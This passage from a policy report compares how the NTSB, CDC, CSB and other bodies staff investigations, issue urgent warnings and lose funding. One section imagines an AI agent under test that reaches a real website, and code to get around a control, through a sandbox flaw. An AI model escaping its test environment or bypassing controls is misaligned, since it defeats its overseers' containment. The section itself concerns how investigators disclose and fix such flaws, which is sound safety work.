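Let *λ* be the number of launches a year, *T* the number of days each launch occupies a team, and *m* the number of teams. The average load, *a*, is the number of teams that would be away at a typical moment if there were always another one to send:

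*a* = *λT* ÷ 365

Chance that all *m* teams are away = (*a*<sup>*m*</sup> ÷ *m*!) ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*² ÷ 2! + … + *a*<sup>*m*</sup> ÷ *m*!)

The exclamation mark means multiplying together every whole number up to that one, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

This example assumes 12 launches a year, each occupying a team for 15 days. Twelve is realistic for the NTSB's largest launches, judging by the short background reports its staff write when a Board member travels with a team. They completed 11 of these in 2025, according to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Fifteen days allows for the usual four to ten days on scene, plus travel, rest and the first follow-up visits.

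The load is 12 × 15 ÷ 365 = 0.493. With two teams, the numerator is 0.493² ÷ 2 = 0.122 and the denominator is 1 + 0.493 + 0.122 = 1.615, which gives 7.5 percent.

| Teams | Chance that all are away | Launches missed per year | Share of the year each team is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 4.0 | 33% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 0.9 | 23% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 0.15 | 16% |

With three teams, the unit would miss about one launch every seven years, but each team would be at home 84 percent of the year. An auditor who looked only at the last column might recommend cutting a team, but with two teams the unit would miss six times as many launches.

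The length of each launch affects the result as much as the number of launches does. If each launch occupied a team for 30 days, a unit with two teams would have both away 20 percent of the time, and a unit with three would have all of them away 6 percent of the time. A unit that counts only its days on scene will underestimate how many teams it needs, because investigators still have tests to attend and interviews to finish after they leave the scene.

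The formula also assumes that emergencies occur independently of one another. In early 2025, four accidents that the NTSB lists among its significant investigations happened within 12 days: the collision near Reagan National on 29 January, a Learjet crash in Philadelphia on 31 January that killed seven, a Cessna crash in Alaska on 6 February that killed ten, and a fatal runway accident in Scottsdale, Arizona, on 10 February. A week later, NTSB staff went to Toronto, where a regional jet had overturned on landing.

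This run may have been chance. At 12 accidents a year, random timing alone would produce four within 12 days about once a decade. But emergencies can also have a common cause, such as a defective part, a hard winter or a pandemic like the one in 2009. Publicity can also bunch deployments together, since officials may send a team to an accident they would have left to a regional investigator in a quieter month.

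When accidents cluster, the formula underestimates the chance that both teams are away. Suppose the same 12 launches come as six pairs, with both accidents in a pair on the same day. The two teams leave and return together, so they act like one team that goes out six times a year. The load is then 6 × 15 ÷ 365 = 0.247, and the chance that both teams are away when the next pair occurs is 0.247 ÷ 1.247, or 20 percent instead of 7.5 percent.

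In another respect the formula is too pessimistic. A telephone call fails completely if no line is free, but an agency can send part of a team, start with one regional investigator or recall specialists from less urgent work. When emergencies overlap, the agency is therefore more likely to send a smaller team than none, though the investigation may lose evidence that the missing specialist would have recognized.

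### Work between emergencies

Most NTSB cases are much smaller than a go-team investigation. The NTSB launched investigators to 242 domestic events in 2025, 166 of them in aviation. A regional aviation case, typically involving a personal or instructional flight, often has a single investigator. The agency sorts its aviation cases into four classes by how much detail each needs, because many have causes it already understands. The Board itself adopted only 18 of the agency's 1,436 reports in 2025, and staff issued the rest under delegated authority.

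These cases give investigators regular practice in documenting wreckage, interviewing witnesses and questioning manufacturers. Laboratory staff get even more practice. In 2025 they completed 210 reports on broken or damaged materials and read out 529 recorders and other electronic devices. That is about two devices every working day, so a technician who receives a damaged recorder from a major crash has probably opened another one that week.

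Small cases are poorer practice for an investigator-in-charge (IIC). An investigator who examines a light aircraft with one manufacturer's representative does not learn how to run the parties' meetings at a major accident. The agency's senior investigators share only about 11 of the largest launches a year, so none of them runs these meetings often.

NTSB staff get some experience of larger cases from foreign accidents. The agency received notice of 1,086 foreign aviation events in fiscal 2025 and assigned representatives to 455 of them, usually because the aircraft or its engines were American. Its most expensive foreign case that year was the Air India crash at Ahmedabad, which killed all but one of the 242 people on board. The NTSB spent about $303,000 on it, including staff pay.

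Quiet periods also let staff look for patterns that no single accident would reveal. The NTSB compared several in-flight breakups of light aircraft built from Van's designs. The pilots had exceeded the maximum safe speed, which such sleek aircraft can do very quickly, and the airframes had begun to vibrate destructively. The agency warned other pilots in a safety alert in April 2025. In another study, staff reviewed completed cases involving two older Cessna models, found a risk of cracks in part of the landing gear, and recommended that the FAA and the manufacturer make changes.

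Investigators also have a backlog to reduce. The average NTSB investigation took 19 months in 2016 and 22 months in 2020, according to Government Executive. Trains' *NTSB increases staffing, cuts time to complete investigations* (2023) reported that the agency then hired 57 people in one year, expected to hire 70 in the next, and no longer had any investigations more than two years old. Safety+Health (2023) put the backlog that the agency was clearing at nearly 450 cases and reported that the number of rail, pipeline and hazardous materials investigators had grown by almost half.

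By early 2025 the NTSB had almost 1,250 active investigations. It opens about 1,300 domestic cases a year, so if the caseload was steady, a case probably stayed open for an average of 11 or 12 months. The NTSB credits its hiring for the improvement, which is plausible, but shorter reports on routine accidents would also have reduced the average.

Staff can also get practice by helping in another agency's emergency. After Hurricane Helene, the NTSB's disaster assistance staff spent a week in North Carolina helping to set up services for families and a morgue that could handle many bodies. They would need the same skills after an airline crash.

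EIS officers do most of their work for the program or health department that hosts them. The CDC reports that in July 2025, 19 of the 95 officers worked in its center for emerging and animal-borne infections, 13 in its center for immunization and respiratory diseases, and only one in its Office of Readiness and Response. Their daily work can have little to do with emergencies. One officer inspected a cloth dragged through vegetation to collect ticks, and another dressed as a tick at the Pennsylvania Farm Show to attract visitors to an exhibit on Lyme disease and free flu shots.

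Even at the earlier rate of 81 Epi-Aids a year, sending two officers for three weeks each time would take 486 officer-weeks, or about 11 percent of a year's work for 87 officers. The host gets a trained scientist for most of the remaining time, which makes the program easier to justify in a year with few outbreaks. But the host has to give up the officer at short notice, sometimes while it has an urgent problem of its own.

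### A unit that hopes never to do its main job

The Department of Energy's Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST) prepares for a terrorist's nuclear bomb, a lost or damaged American weapon, or a large release of radiation. The government created it in the mid-1970s to judge threats from extortionists who claimed to have a bomb. Its specialists have never had to disable a terrorist's nuclear weapon, so they cannot learn that job from real cases.

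Most of NEST's specialists are scientists, engineers and technicians who have other jobs at the national laboratories, so NEST is mainly a roster. Those who design or maintain nuclear weapons in their regular jobs routinely use much of the knowledge they need in an emergency, and the government does not have to pay for a full-time team that would be idle between emergencies.

The specialists rehearse the rest in exercises, some of them with the FBI and the military. They also practice at events where they expect to find nothing, for example by measuring normal background radiation in a city before a presidential inauguration. These measurements also make it easier to recognize an unusual reading later. A few real emergencies have required the same detection skills. In 1978, the team helped search northern Canada for radioactive debris from a Soviet satellite, and in 2011, Energy Department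 specialists flew radiation surveys around the damaged Fukushima reactors in Japan.

NEST shows that a unit can stay ready without frequent emergencies, but only if its members' ordinary jobs are close to the emergency work and it makes time for exercises. An AI laboratory's engineers would have ordinary jobs close to the emergency work, but they would also have a conflict of interest, as would anyone recruited from industry.

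### How quickly skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles to measure how much of a skill people lose when they stop using it. The loss was close to zero immediately after training and reached 1.4 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary, after more than a year without use. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person would then do about as well as someone around the 8th percentile had done at the end of training.

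Skills faded more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that depended on accuracy than on those that depended on speed. This is a problem for investigators, whose most important early decisions are mental and have to be accurate. Someone who has not worked on a case for a year may still set up equipment quickly but forget which record will disappear first.

A newer review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports on procedures with a physical component. Performance fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month when researchers measured accuracy, and by 0.06 when they measured speed or a mix of the two. Without practice, people lost half their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 for speed and 11 for mixed measures.

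The loss may be smaller in ordinary workplaces. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combines 111 results from 35 manuscripts and finds an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations. For gaps of more than a day, the loss ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 and did not increase steadily with their length. How people learned a task and how closely their other work resembled it may therefore matter as much as the time since they last did it.

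These averages fit a roster member better than an IIC with 20 years of cases, who has had far more practice than someone fresh from a course. Someone who completed the NRC's training for incident investigation teams at the start of 2018 would have had no chance to serve on one by July 2022, more than four years later. People in the 2025 review lost half their gains in accuracy in an eighth of that time.

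The same review suggests holding a refresher about every six months for tasks that depend on accuracy. For a 12-person team, a two-day exercise twice a year would take only 48 working days in total, or about a fifth of one employee's year. The exercise should concentrate on what members rarely do in their other jobs, such as taking the first call with incomplete facts, telling a company what it must preserve, or dividing work among experts who have never met. An exercise that is mostly lecture would do little for these skills.

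### Idle teams and overloaded ones

Critics who say that standing teams sit idle are partly right. Under the assumptions used above, even a single team would be at home for two-thirds of the year, and keeping the chance of missing a launch low requires more time at home. If the staff had no other work, most of their salaries would pay for waiting.

None of the American units leaves its staff idle between emergencies, because they have other cases or other jobs. Idleness would be a stronger objection to a new unit in a field with few recorded incidents, which might not have enough small cases to keep its staff busy. Such a unit could start with fewer permanent investigators and a larger roster, then hire as the caseload grew.

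There is more evidence for the opposite problem, that routine work takes up time staff need for emergencies. Flying reported in 2025 that the NTSB had 427 employees and that its chair, Jennifer Homendy, wanted 485 to 500. An agency head has an interest in asking for more staff, but other evidence supports her. The NTSB acknowledged in its account of 2024 that limited resources had kept it from conducting some railroad and transit investigations. Its 2025 report to Congress still has a 20-page appendix on investigations it did not complete, including some that the law required.

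The agency may also have trouble judging how many people it needs. In 2023, GAO recommended that the agency assess its workforce needs better and use more data when deciding where to put its resources. Total headcount is a poor measure of readiness, since 20 more report writers would not provide a second meteorologist.

Emergencies disrupt routine work. A dozen people away for 15 days lose 180 person-days of work on other cases, and a major investigation then occupies some of them for a year or more. If every investigator already has a full caseload, each launch delays dozens of smaller reports, and managers have a reason to send fewer people next time. Some spare capacity prevents this. A unit can protect that capacity by giving investigators lighter caseloads during their weeks on call and naming colleagues to take over their urgent cases if they deploy.

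Managers would find that easier to defend if they measured readiness as carefully as output. The main results table in the NTSB's 2025 report counts launches, reports, laboratory examinations and outreach events. It does not show how quickly teams left, how often a specialty had nobody available, or how many investigators had gone a year without a major case.

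## Urgent recommendations issued before an investigation ends

An investigator can often show that something is dangerous before anyone knows why an accident happened. Within six weeks of the January 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport, the NTSB asked the FAA to close part of a helicopter route. The agency took almost a year to determine the probable cause. Early warnings can also be wrong. In 2011, German officials blamed Spanish cucumbers for an outbreak that came from sprouts.

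### How the NTSB issues one

The NTSB marks a recommendation urgent if the action needs immediate attention to avoid imminent loss in a similar accident, according to its *Status Definitions* (archived in 2008). Recipients should typically finish the work within a year, which leaves time for measures such as redesigning a part or rewriting a rule.

The law sets no particular standard of proof for NTSB recommendations. Under the U.S. Code, an NTSB report that makes a recommendation must explain the evidence behind it, including any outside studies and examples of companies that have already taken similar steps. This requirement must not delay an urgent recommendation that the Board considers necessary to avoid immediate loss, death or injury. The NTSB does no formal cost-benefit studies of its recommendations.

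Staff draft urgent recommendations and Board members vote on them. The Board needs three members to function, and it will have three once Michael Graham retires, according to Eno Transportation Weekly's *NTSB’s Graham Resigning from Board* (2026). With one more vacancy, the agency could still send a go-team to an accident but could not approve an urgent recommendation.

The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, to reply in writing within 90 days to a recommendation addressed to the Secretary. The reply must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all. It must also give a timetable for anything the department accepts and reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB publishes both the recommendation and the reply. This section of the law does not require private companies to reply, and the NTSB has a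 status category for recipients who never answer.

The NTSB cannot force anyone to act on a recommendation, so it keeps the recommendation open, monitors progress and eventually votes to close it as acceptable, unacceptable or one of several other outcomes. The process usually takes several years.

Urgent recommendations are a small share of the NTSB's total. The agency issued 131 recommendations in 2025, of which 14 were urgent, according to its *Safety Recommendations* page. In 2024 it issued more than 130, of which four were urgent, according to its *2024 Annual Report to Congress*.

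The NTSB has published acceptance rates for its recommendations overall, without separating out the urgent ones. *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists rates between 80.5 and 82.5 percent from 1988 to 2008. Rates this steady are probably cumulative, so a bad year would barely show. In 2025 the NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, counting each recipient separately. Most of these were probably several years old, so they are little help in judging how recipients respond in the first weeks after receiving a recommendation.

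### The helicopter route near Reagan National

| Date | Days since the collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | 6 | The FAA temporarily restricts helicopters over the river near the airport |
| 19 February | 21 | The FAA replaces this with a similar notice that lasts until 31 March |
| 7 March | 37 | Date on the NTSB's urgent report |
| 11 March | 41 | The NTSB publishes the report; the Transportation Secretary accepts its recommendations within hours |
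| 14 March | 44 | The FAA permanently closes the section of the route |
| 2 May | 93 | The NTSB closes its recommendation on the route but keeps open the one on finding an alternative |
| 27 January 2026 | 363 | Date on the NTSB's final report |

The NTSB's ten-page *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) relied mainly on geometry and past close calls. Route 4 took helicopters along the east bank of the Potomac at no more than 200 feet. Investigators used FAA charts and measurements from aerial photographs to calculate that a helicopter at that height over the shoreline would be about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal approach to runway 33. The route had no side boundaries, so a helicopter could fly farther out over the river, where the gap was smaller.

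Investigators counted 15,214 close calls from October 2021 to December 2024, or about 13 a day, in which a helicopter and a commercial airplane were within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Records going back to 2011 showed that at least once a month, airliner pilots received a collision-avoidance instruction to climb, descend or hold their altitude because of a helicopter.

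Investigators could assemble this evidence in 37 days partly because the FAA and the airlines had been collecting the data for years, though nobody had used it to fix the route.

The recommendation did not depend on knowing what the helicopter's crew had heard or why they were too high. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), found that the crew had missed the word "circling" in the controller's description of the airplane's approach because of poor reception. Later, someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that." The helicopter was at about 278 feet when the aircraft collided. Even if the crew had heard every word and stayed below 200 feet, the route would have left too little room between the two aircraft.

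The NTSB also considered the disruption that closing the route would cause. About 4 percent of arrivals used runway 33 and 5 percent of departures used runway 15, which is the same runway in the opposite direction. The agency therefore asked the FAA to prohibit helicopters on that section of Route 4 only while airplanes were landing on runway 33 or departing from runway 15. But police, Coast Guard and other government flights needed a way through, and making them wait would have added to controllers' work. In a second urgent recommendation, the NTSB asked the FAA to designate an alternative route. Members of Congress supported looking for one but did not want helicopters moved over homes, according to the Office of Rep. Beyer's *Congressional Response Letter to NTSB Preliminary Report*.

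Capital News Service's *On NTSB recommendations, FAA closes helicopter route near DC airport* (2025) reported that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy accepted both recommendations on the FAA's behalf the same day. Three days later, the FAA (2025) closed the section permanently, whichever runway was in use, and announced that it would keep urgent helicopter flights a set distance from airplanes. The NTSB classified the response as exceeding what it had asked for.

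The FAA took longer to arrange the alternative route. In January 2026 it told the NTSB that it had added a new path with a defined width and redrawn several helicopter zones, and that it would send its final response later.

The FAA also looked for the same danger elsewhere, starting with eight metropolitan areas that had charted helicopter routes. It finished a nationwide audit of its helicopter charts in November 2025 and aimed to complete the necessary updates by 29 October 2026.

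This speed is weak evidence of how recipients usually respond, because this was a major disaster in the capital, the FAA had already imposed a temporary restriction, and closing the route did not require new equipment. By contrast, in 2016 the NTSB made a less prominent recommendation that the FAA include two midair collisions as examples in controller training. The agencies corresponded about it until 2023, when the NTSB closed the recommendation and classified the FAA's response as unacceptable because the FAA did not intend to use the examples.

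### What the final report added

In addition to the two urgent recommendations, the final report made 50 new ones. Thirty-three went to the FAA, eight to the Army, five to a military policy board on aviation and two to the Department of Transportation. The department's inspector general and RTCA, a body that develops aviation equipment standards, received one each.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* supports the early judgment. Its probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway approach. It also cites the FAA's failure to review its routes and data, heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, the tower team's workload, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors. These findings required interviews, simulations and a three-day hearing, and led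 to recommendations on training, staffing procedures, airport traffic and safety management.

One of the largest changes would require aircraft to carry ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby traffic. The NTSB wants it on every aircraft that flies where the FAA already requires the matching transmitter. In a simulation, the airliner's crew would have received alerts 59 and 35 seconds before the collision, according to the NTSB (2026). Requiring ADS-B In costs far more than closing part of a route and is much harder to undo, so waiting for stronger evidence was reasonable.

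It has also led to a longer political dispute. In February 2026 the NTSB objected that a House bill, the ALERT Act, would not fully implement its recommendations. A month later, the NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) said a revised version would address the recommendations. The House passed the bill in April by 396 votes to 10, but the two chambers had not reconciled their versions when Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* reported on the dispute.

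### Warnings with more and less force

Other agencies can issue early warnings too, but what recipients must do about them varies.

| Warning | What recipients must do |
|---|---|
| NTSB urgent recommendation | The Transportation Secretary must reply within 90 days but may refuse |
| Chemical Safety Board urgent recommendation | Companies may refuse; the Environmental Protection Agency and the Labor Department must reply within 180 days |
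| NRC bulletin | Plant operators must report back, usually on whether they have the problem and what they are doing about it |
| NRC order | Plant operators must comply |
| CDC advice during an outbreak | The public may ignore it |

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates industrial chemical accidents and, like the NTSB, has no power to make rules. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The refinery had two more serious incidents before the CSB, on 17 August, 147 days after the explosion, urged BP to appoint an independent panel to examine safety at its American refineries. BP agreed, and a panel chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker reported in January 2007.

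The CSB issued urgent recommendations about trailers on 25 October 2005, 216 days after the explosion. Everyone killed had been in or near temporary work trailers close to the unit that exploded. The CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, to write new guidance on where refineries could put trailers, and asked it and another association to warn their members in the meantime. Neither request depended on knowing why operators had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which the CSB explained in its final report in March 2007. The CSB could probably have issued the warning months earlier, because it was clear almost at once where the victims had been.

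As a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can require plant operators to report information. Workers found the corroded reactor lid at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in March 2002. Within about two weeks, the NRC issued a bulletin that gave operators of similar reactors 15 days to report on the condition of their own lids. In February 2003 it ordered regular inspections.

The NRC had been slower the previous autumn. Its staff had drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of 2001 so that the company could check for cracks in the nozzles on the lid. The NRC did not issue the order and let the plant run until mid-February. No accident followed, but the corrosion went undetected for several more weeks.

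The CDC often has to advise the public before it knows exactly where a contaminated food came from. On 20 November 2018, with 32 people ill in 11 states, it told Americans not to eat any romaine lettuce. Investigators had not yet identified a grower, supplier or brand. Six days later, the CDC narrowed the warning to lettuce from parts of California. The broad advice cost growers elsewhere some sales, but consumers could follow it immediately and officials could soon relax it.

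### The Spanish cucumbers

In May 2011 an unusually dangerous strain of *E. coli* began causing bloody diarrhea and kidney failure in northern Germany. Investigators interviewed patients and healthy people about what they had eaten. On 25 May, federal authorities advised people not to eat raw tomatoes, cucumbers or leafy salads, especially in northern Germany.

The next day, Hamburg's health minister announced that laboratory staff had found dangerous *E. coli* on cucumbers from Spain. By 31 May, further tests had shown that the bacteria on the cucumbers were not the outbreak strain. On 10 June, German authorities named sprouts as the source and withdrew the advice about the other vegetables. European investigators later traced the likely origin to fenugreek seeds imported from Egypt. The outbreak made nearly 4,000 people ill and killed more than 50.

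Spanish growers estimated their losses at €200 million a week. The European Union set aside €210 million to compensate vegetable growers across Europe, who had thrown away crops.

Officials in Hamburg had some evidence. The cucumbers carried harmful bacteria, and patients were more likely than healthy people to have eaten raw vegetables. But officials treated the dangerous *E. coli* on the cucumbers as if it were the outbreak strain. They could have withdrawn the cucumbers from sale and told the public that tests were continuing, without naming Spain as the source.

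The mistake may also have harmed people's health. A false explanation can make people less careful about the real source, and the official advice did not mention sprouts. Many patients did not remember eating sprouts, which are easy to overlook in a salad. Investigators traced the illness to sprouts partly by using restaurant recipes and order records to work out what groups of diners had eaten.

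### A test for acting early

These cases suggest that an investigator should warn early when the hazard is established, the recommended measure is reversible and delay is dangerous. The investigator can do this before determining the cause of the accident, but needs direct evidence of the hazard, such as the 75-foot gap, rather than a plausible account of what might have happened.

A mistaken warning is easier to reverse for some people than for others. German shoppers could start buying cucumbers again in June, but Spanish farmers who had destroyed their crops in May could no longer sell them. Investigators should therefore ask who would be harmed by a mistaken warning, and whether a narrower warning would protect people just as well.

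A simple calculation can help compare measures. Let *p* be the chance that the hazard exists in the place receiving the warning, and *r* the chance that, if it does, it will cause an incident before better evidence arrives. *L* is the loss that the measure would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the measure during that time, including anything nobody can recover later. An early warning is worthwhile if:

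*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Naming Spain greatly increased *C* but did little to prevent further illness, because officials had already told people to avoid all raw cucumbers. Closing Route 4 had modest drawbacks and protected every airliner using that approach.

The three values on the left are often little more than guesses, particularly for a new technology. The calculation can still show which guess matters most and whether weaker evidence would justify a cheaper measure.

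### A flaw in a shared AI test environment

Suppose another developer has an incident like the State Department forms case, in which an agent under test turns to a real website after the practice copy fails to load. On the third day, investigators find that the test environment leaves the agent's internet connection open whenever a practice page fails. The developer bought the environment from a supplier that has sold it to at least four competitors.

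Investigators can confirm the hazard before they know why the agent looked for the real site. They can make a practice page fail and check whether a harmless request reaches an outside computer they control. If it does, the connection is open, regardless of how any particular model behaves.

They might estimate a 60 percent chance that a given competitor has the same flaw, a 5 percent chance that the flaw would cause an incident there in the next week, and a $20 million loss if it did.

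0.60 × 0.05 × $20 million = $600,000

Asking the competitor to check its settings and block outside connections might cost $20,000 in staff time, so the warning should go out immediately. Pausing all its agent tests for a week might cost $5 million, which this estimate would not justify. If the possible loss were $500 million, the expected loss would rise to $15 million and the pause would be worthwhile. Investigators could first ask developers to check their settings, then recommend a pause only to those that find the flaw but cannot fix it quickly.

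They should tell people in this order:

1. **Within hours:** the developer and the supplier, so they can stop the affected tests, and anyone whose computers the agent reached, so they can check for damage and preserve their records.
2. **The same day:** all the supplier's other customers, at the same time. Each should have a contact with the authority to stop a test.
3. **Over the next few days:** government cybersecurity staff, and other developers and testing organizations that may have built similar environments themselves.
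4. **Once most recipients have fixed the flaw, or a deadline has passed:** the public.

Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. That would be too long here, because a developer can block a connection in an afternoon. A week might be enough for most recipients. The public should hear sooner if people need to protect themselves or if details have already leaked.

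The private warning should describe the condition that creates the danger, how to check for it and how to fix it. It should not include the prompts the agent received, the full sequence of its actions or any working code it wrote to get around a control. A recipient that cannot find the flaw without these details could get them by phone from a named investigator. The supplier's competitors do not need to know which developer had the incident, at least at first, though the developer's name should appear in the public account.

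Even a careful warning can reveal a flaw, because a skilled reader can often work it out from the repair. An agent with web access could also retrieve a published description before every system had been fixed. But a warning sent to only a few developers misses those the investigators do not know about, most likely smaller companies. The public version could tell every developer to make outside connections fail closed, meaning that they shut off when something breaks, without explaining how the agent got through.

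Each warning should separate what investigators have confirmed from what they suspect and give the time of the next update. Recipients should have a short deadline, perhaps 48 hours, to report whether they found the flaw and fixed it. If most find nothing, investigators should correct their estimate of how widespread the flaw is and tell everyone who received the original warning.

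## How investigative bodies lose staff, authority or funding

In fiscal year 2025 the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) received reports of 120 serious chemical incidents and sent staff to investigate six new ones. It had the legal authority to investigate more but had too few staff. The Cyber Safety Review Board lost all its members in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation. The CDC's Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) survived two rounds of threatened job cuts that year, though its classes are about half their earlier size.

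### Too few investigators at the Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the CSB in 1990 on the model of the NTSB. It has five seats, which the president fills with the Senate's consent for five-year terms. The law requires it to investigate any chemical incident that kills or seriously injures a member of the public.

At the end of September 2025 the CSB had 42 full-time staff, about a tenth as many as the NTSB. Three Board seats and two investigator posts were vacant, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026). A federal hiring freeze had stopped the agency from filling important posts, and recruiting the five people it hired that year took an average of 156 days each.

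The CSB attributes its low share of on-scene investigations to a lack of resources. In 2025 it began publishing short summaries of incidents it had been unable to attend. The first three volumes cover 81 incidents, which together caused 14 deaths and more than $3.5 billion in property damage. A low share isn't a failure in itself, since the NTSB also stays away from many small accidents.

The CSB has long been short of staff. In fiscal 2015 it investigated one of 27 fatal chemical accidents, according to an audit summarized in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Chemicals* (2016). The auditors also described low morale and poor management under a chairman who had left in March 2015. By September 2020 the Board had a single member, Katherine Lemos, who maintained that she could lawfully act as a "quorum of one," according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board moving forward with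 ‘quorum of one,’ adds staff*. A year later the agency had 29 people.

Unfinished investigations piled up at the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) as staff left. In July 2022 it had 17, some dating from 2016. Under new leadership it issued reports on six of them by the end of that year and on the other 11 by 26 December 2023, according to its *FY 2025 Budget Request*. Hiring helped the agency clear the backlog. It grew from 30 people to 39 in the year to September 2023, adding four investigators and a supervisor.

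The CSB also took on few new cases while it finished the old ones. The same budget request, from early 2024, lists only two current investigations. The CSB had started a third, into an explosion that killed seven people in West Reading, Pennsylvania, but stopped when the NTSB determined that it had jurisdiction. An agency judged only by its backlog would have a reason to avoid new deployments, so the number of new deployments needs to appear beside the backlog.

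The CSB calls the three years to September 2025 one of its most productive periods. It issued 22 final reports in that time, 17 of them from its backlog. The four it issued in fiscal 2025 took between 365 and 465 days each, which is respectable for investigations of this size.

The inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who also oversees the CSB, had recommended inexpensive ways to prevent another backlog, including filling investigator posts quickly, planning how departing staff would hand over their work, and updating the procedures for writing and reviewing reports (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2022).

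### Six proposals to close it

The Trump administration has proposed closing the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) six times since 2017, according to Safety+Health, and Congress had refused every request before the latest one. That request appears in the CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027*, in which the agency had to ask for $0 on the president's behalf. The stated purpose is to "streamline functions across government."

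The White House argues that the CSB duplicates work by the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, disagreed in WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). He said those agencies mainly look for broken rules, while the CSB also looks for causes that no rule covers. For example, CSB investigators blamed a 2010 toxic leak at a DuPont plant in Belle, West Virginia, on poor planning, poor communication between operators and deferred maintenance. Barab has the better argument, although several agencies do visit the same site and interview many of the same people.

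In 2026 a House subcommittee approved about $8.2 million for the CSB for fiscal 2027, a cut of more than 41 percent. On 26 May a tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, imploded and killed 11 people. The CSB opened an investigation within a day, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* (2026). The following week the full House committee approved $14 million instead, as KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) reported.

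The smaller sum would have paid for almost nothing except salaries. For fiscal 2024 the CSB planned to spend $9.69 million on pay and benefits for 52 people, or about $186,000 each. At that rate, 42 staff and two Board members cost:

44 × $186,000 = $8.2 million

That leaves no money for travel, laboratory tests or rent.

At the end of November 2026 the CSB's funding was still unsettled. A stopgap law was keeping federal agencies open until 11 December, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had released its version of the bill that normally funds the CSB, but Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) described the wider budget talks as deadlocked.

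The Board may run out of members first. It has had two since July 2025, and both terms end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board’s effectiveness* (2026). The CSB says vacancies haven't prevented it from doing its core work, and its record with two or three members supports that. But if it had no members, nobody could approve the reports its investigators finished.

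### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 to study major cyber incidents. Its members were federal officials and private-sector experts who all had other jobs. It could not issue subpoenas, and it borrowed its support staff from CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency.

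The board completed three reviews, according to Gizmodo: the Log4Shell flaw in widely used software, the hacking group Lapsus$, and the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft Exchange Online, a hosted email service. In that intrusion, hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the tokens that show a user has logged in, so they could read government email without anyone's password.

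The board's 2024 report on the intrusion found that Microsoft could have prevented the attack, identified failures in the response and criticized the company's security culture, according to Lawfare. Microsoft cooperated voluntarily and, after repeated questions from the board, corrected its public explanation of how the hackers might have obtained the key. A body without subpoena power can therefore do useful work when a company has a reason to cooperate, such as keeping the government as a customer, but a company with less to lose could have refused.

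Critics objected that members of the Cyber Safety Review Board had conflicts of interest. Some members worked for companies that competed with Microsoft or sold security products, and so might gain from a harsh report. The deputy chair, Heather Adkins of Google, recused herself from the Microsoft review for this reason. Recusal deals with the most obvious conflicts, but in a small industry it can also exclude the people who understand the technology best.

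In late 2024 the board began a fourth review, into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had penetrated at least nine American telecommunications companies. On 20 January 2025 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the board's. In his memo he cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources," according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. He invited the former members to reapply.

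*DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a blog post by a computer scientist who had worked with two of the department's other committees, called the decision political and predicted that new members would tell the department what it wanted to hear. A new administration may reasonably want its own advisers, but this one neither let the existing members finish the Salt Typhoon review first nor appointed replacements quickly, though it could have done either.

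The order that created the board remained in force after the dismissals. The administration had still not appointed new members when a former official who helped create the board wrote about it in Lawfare. Members of Congress have since proposed successor bodies.

### Job cuts at the Epidemic Intelligence Service

Officials announced two rounds of dismissals at the EIS in 2025 and later withdrew most of them. In mid-February the government moved to dismiss about 1,300 probationary CDC employees, and managers told first-year EIS officers to expect to be among them. Within days the officers learned that they would stay, according to press reports at the time. The federal hiring freeze also threatened the program until officials exempted it, CBS News reported.

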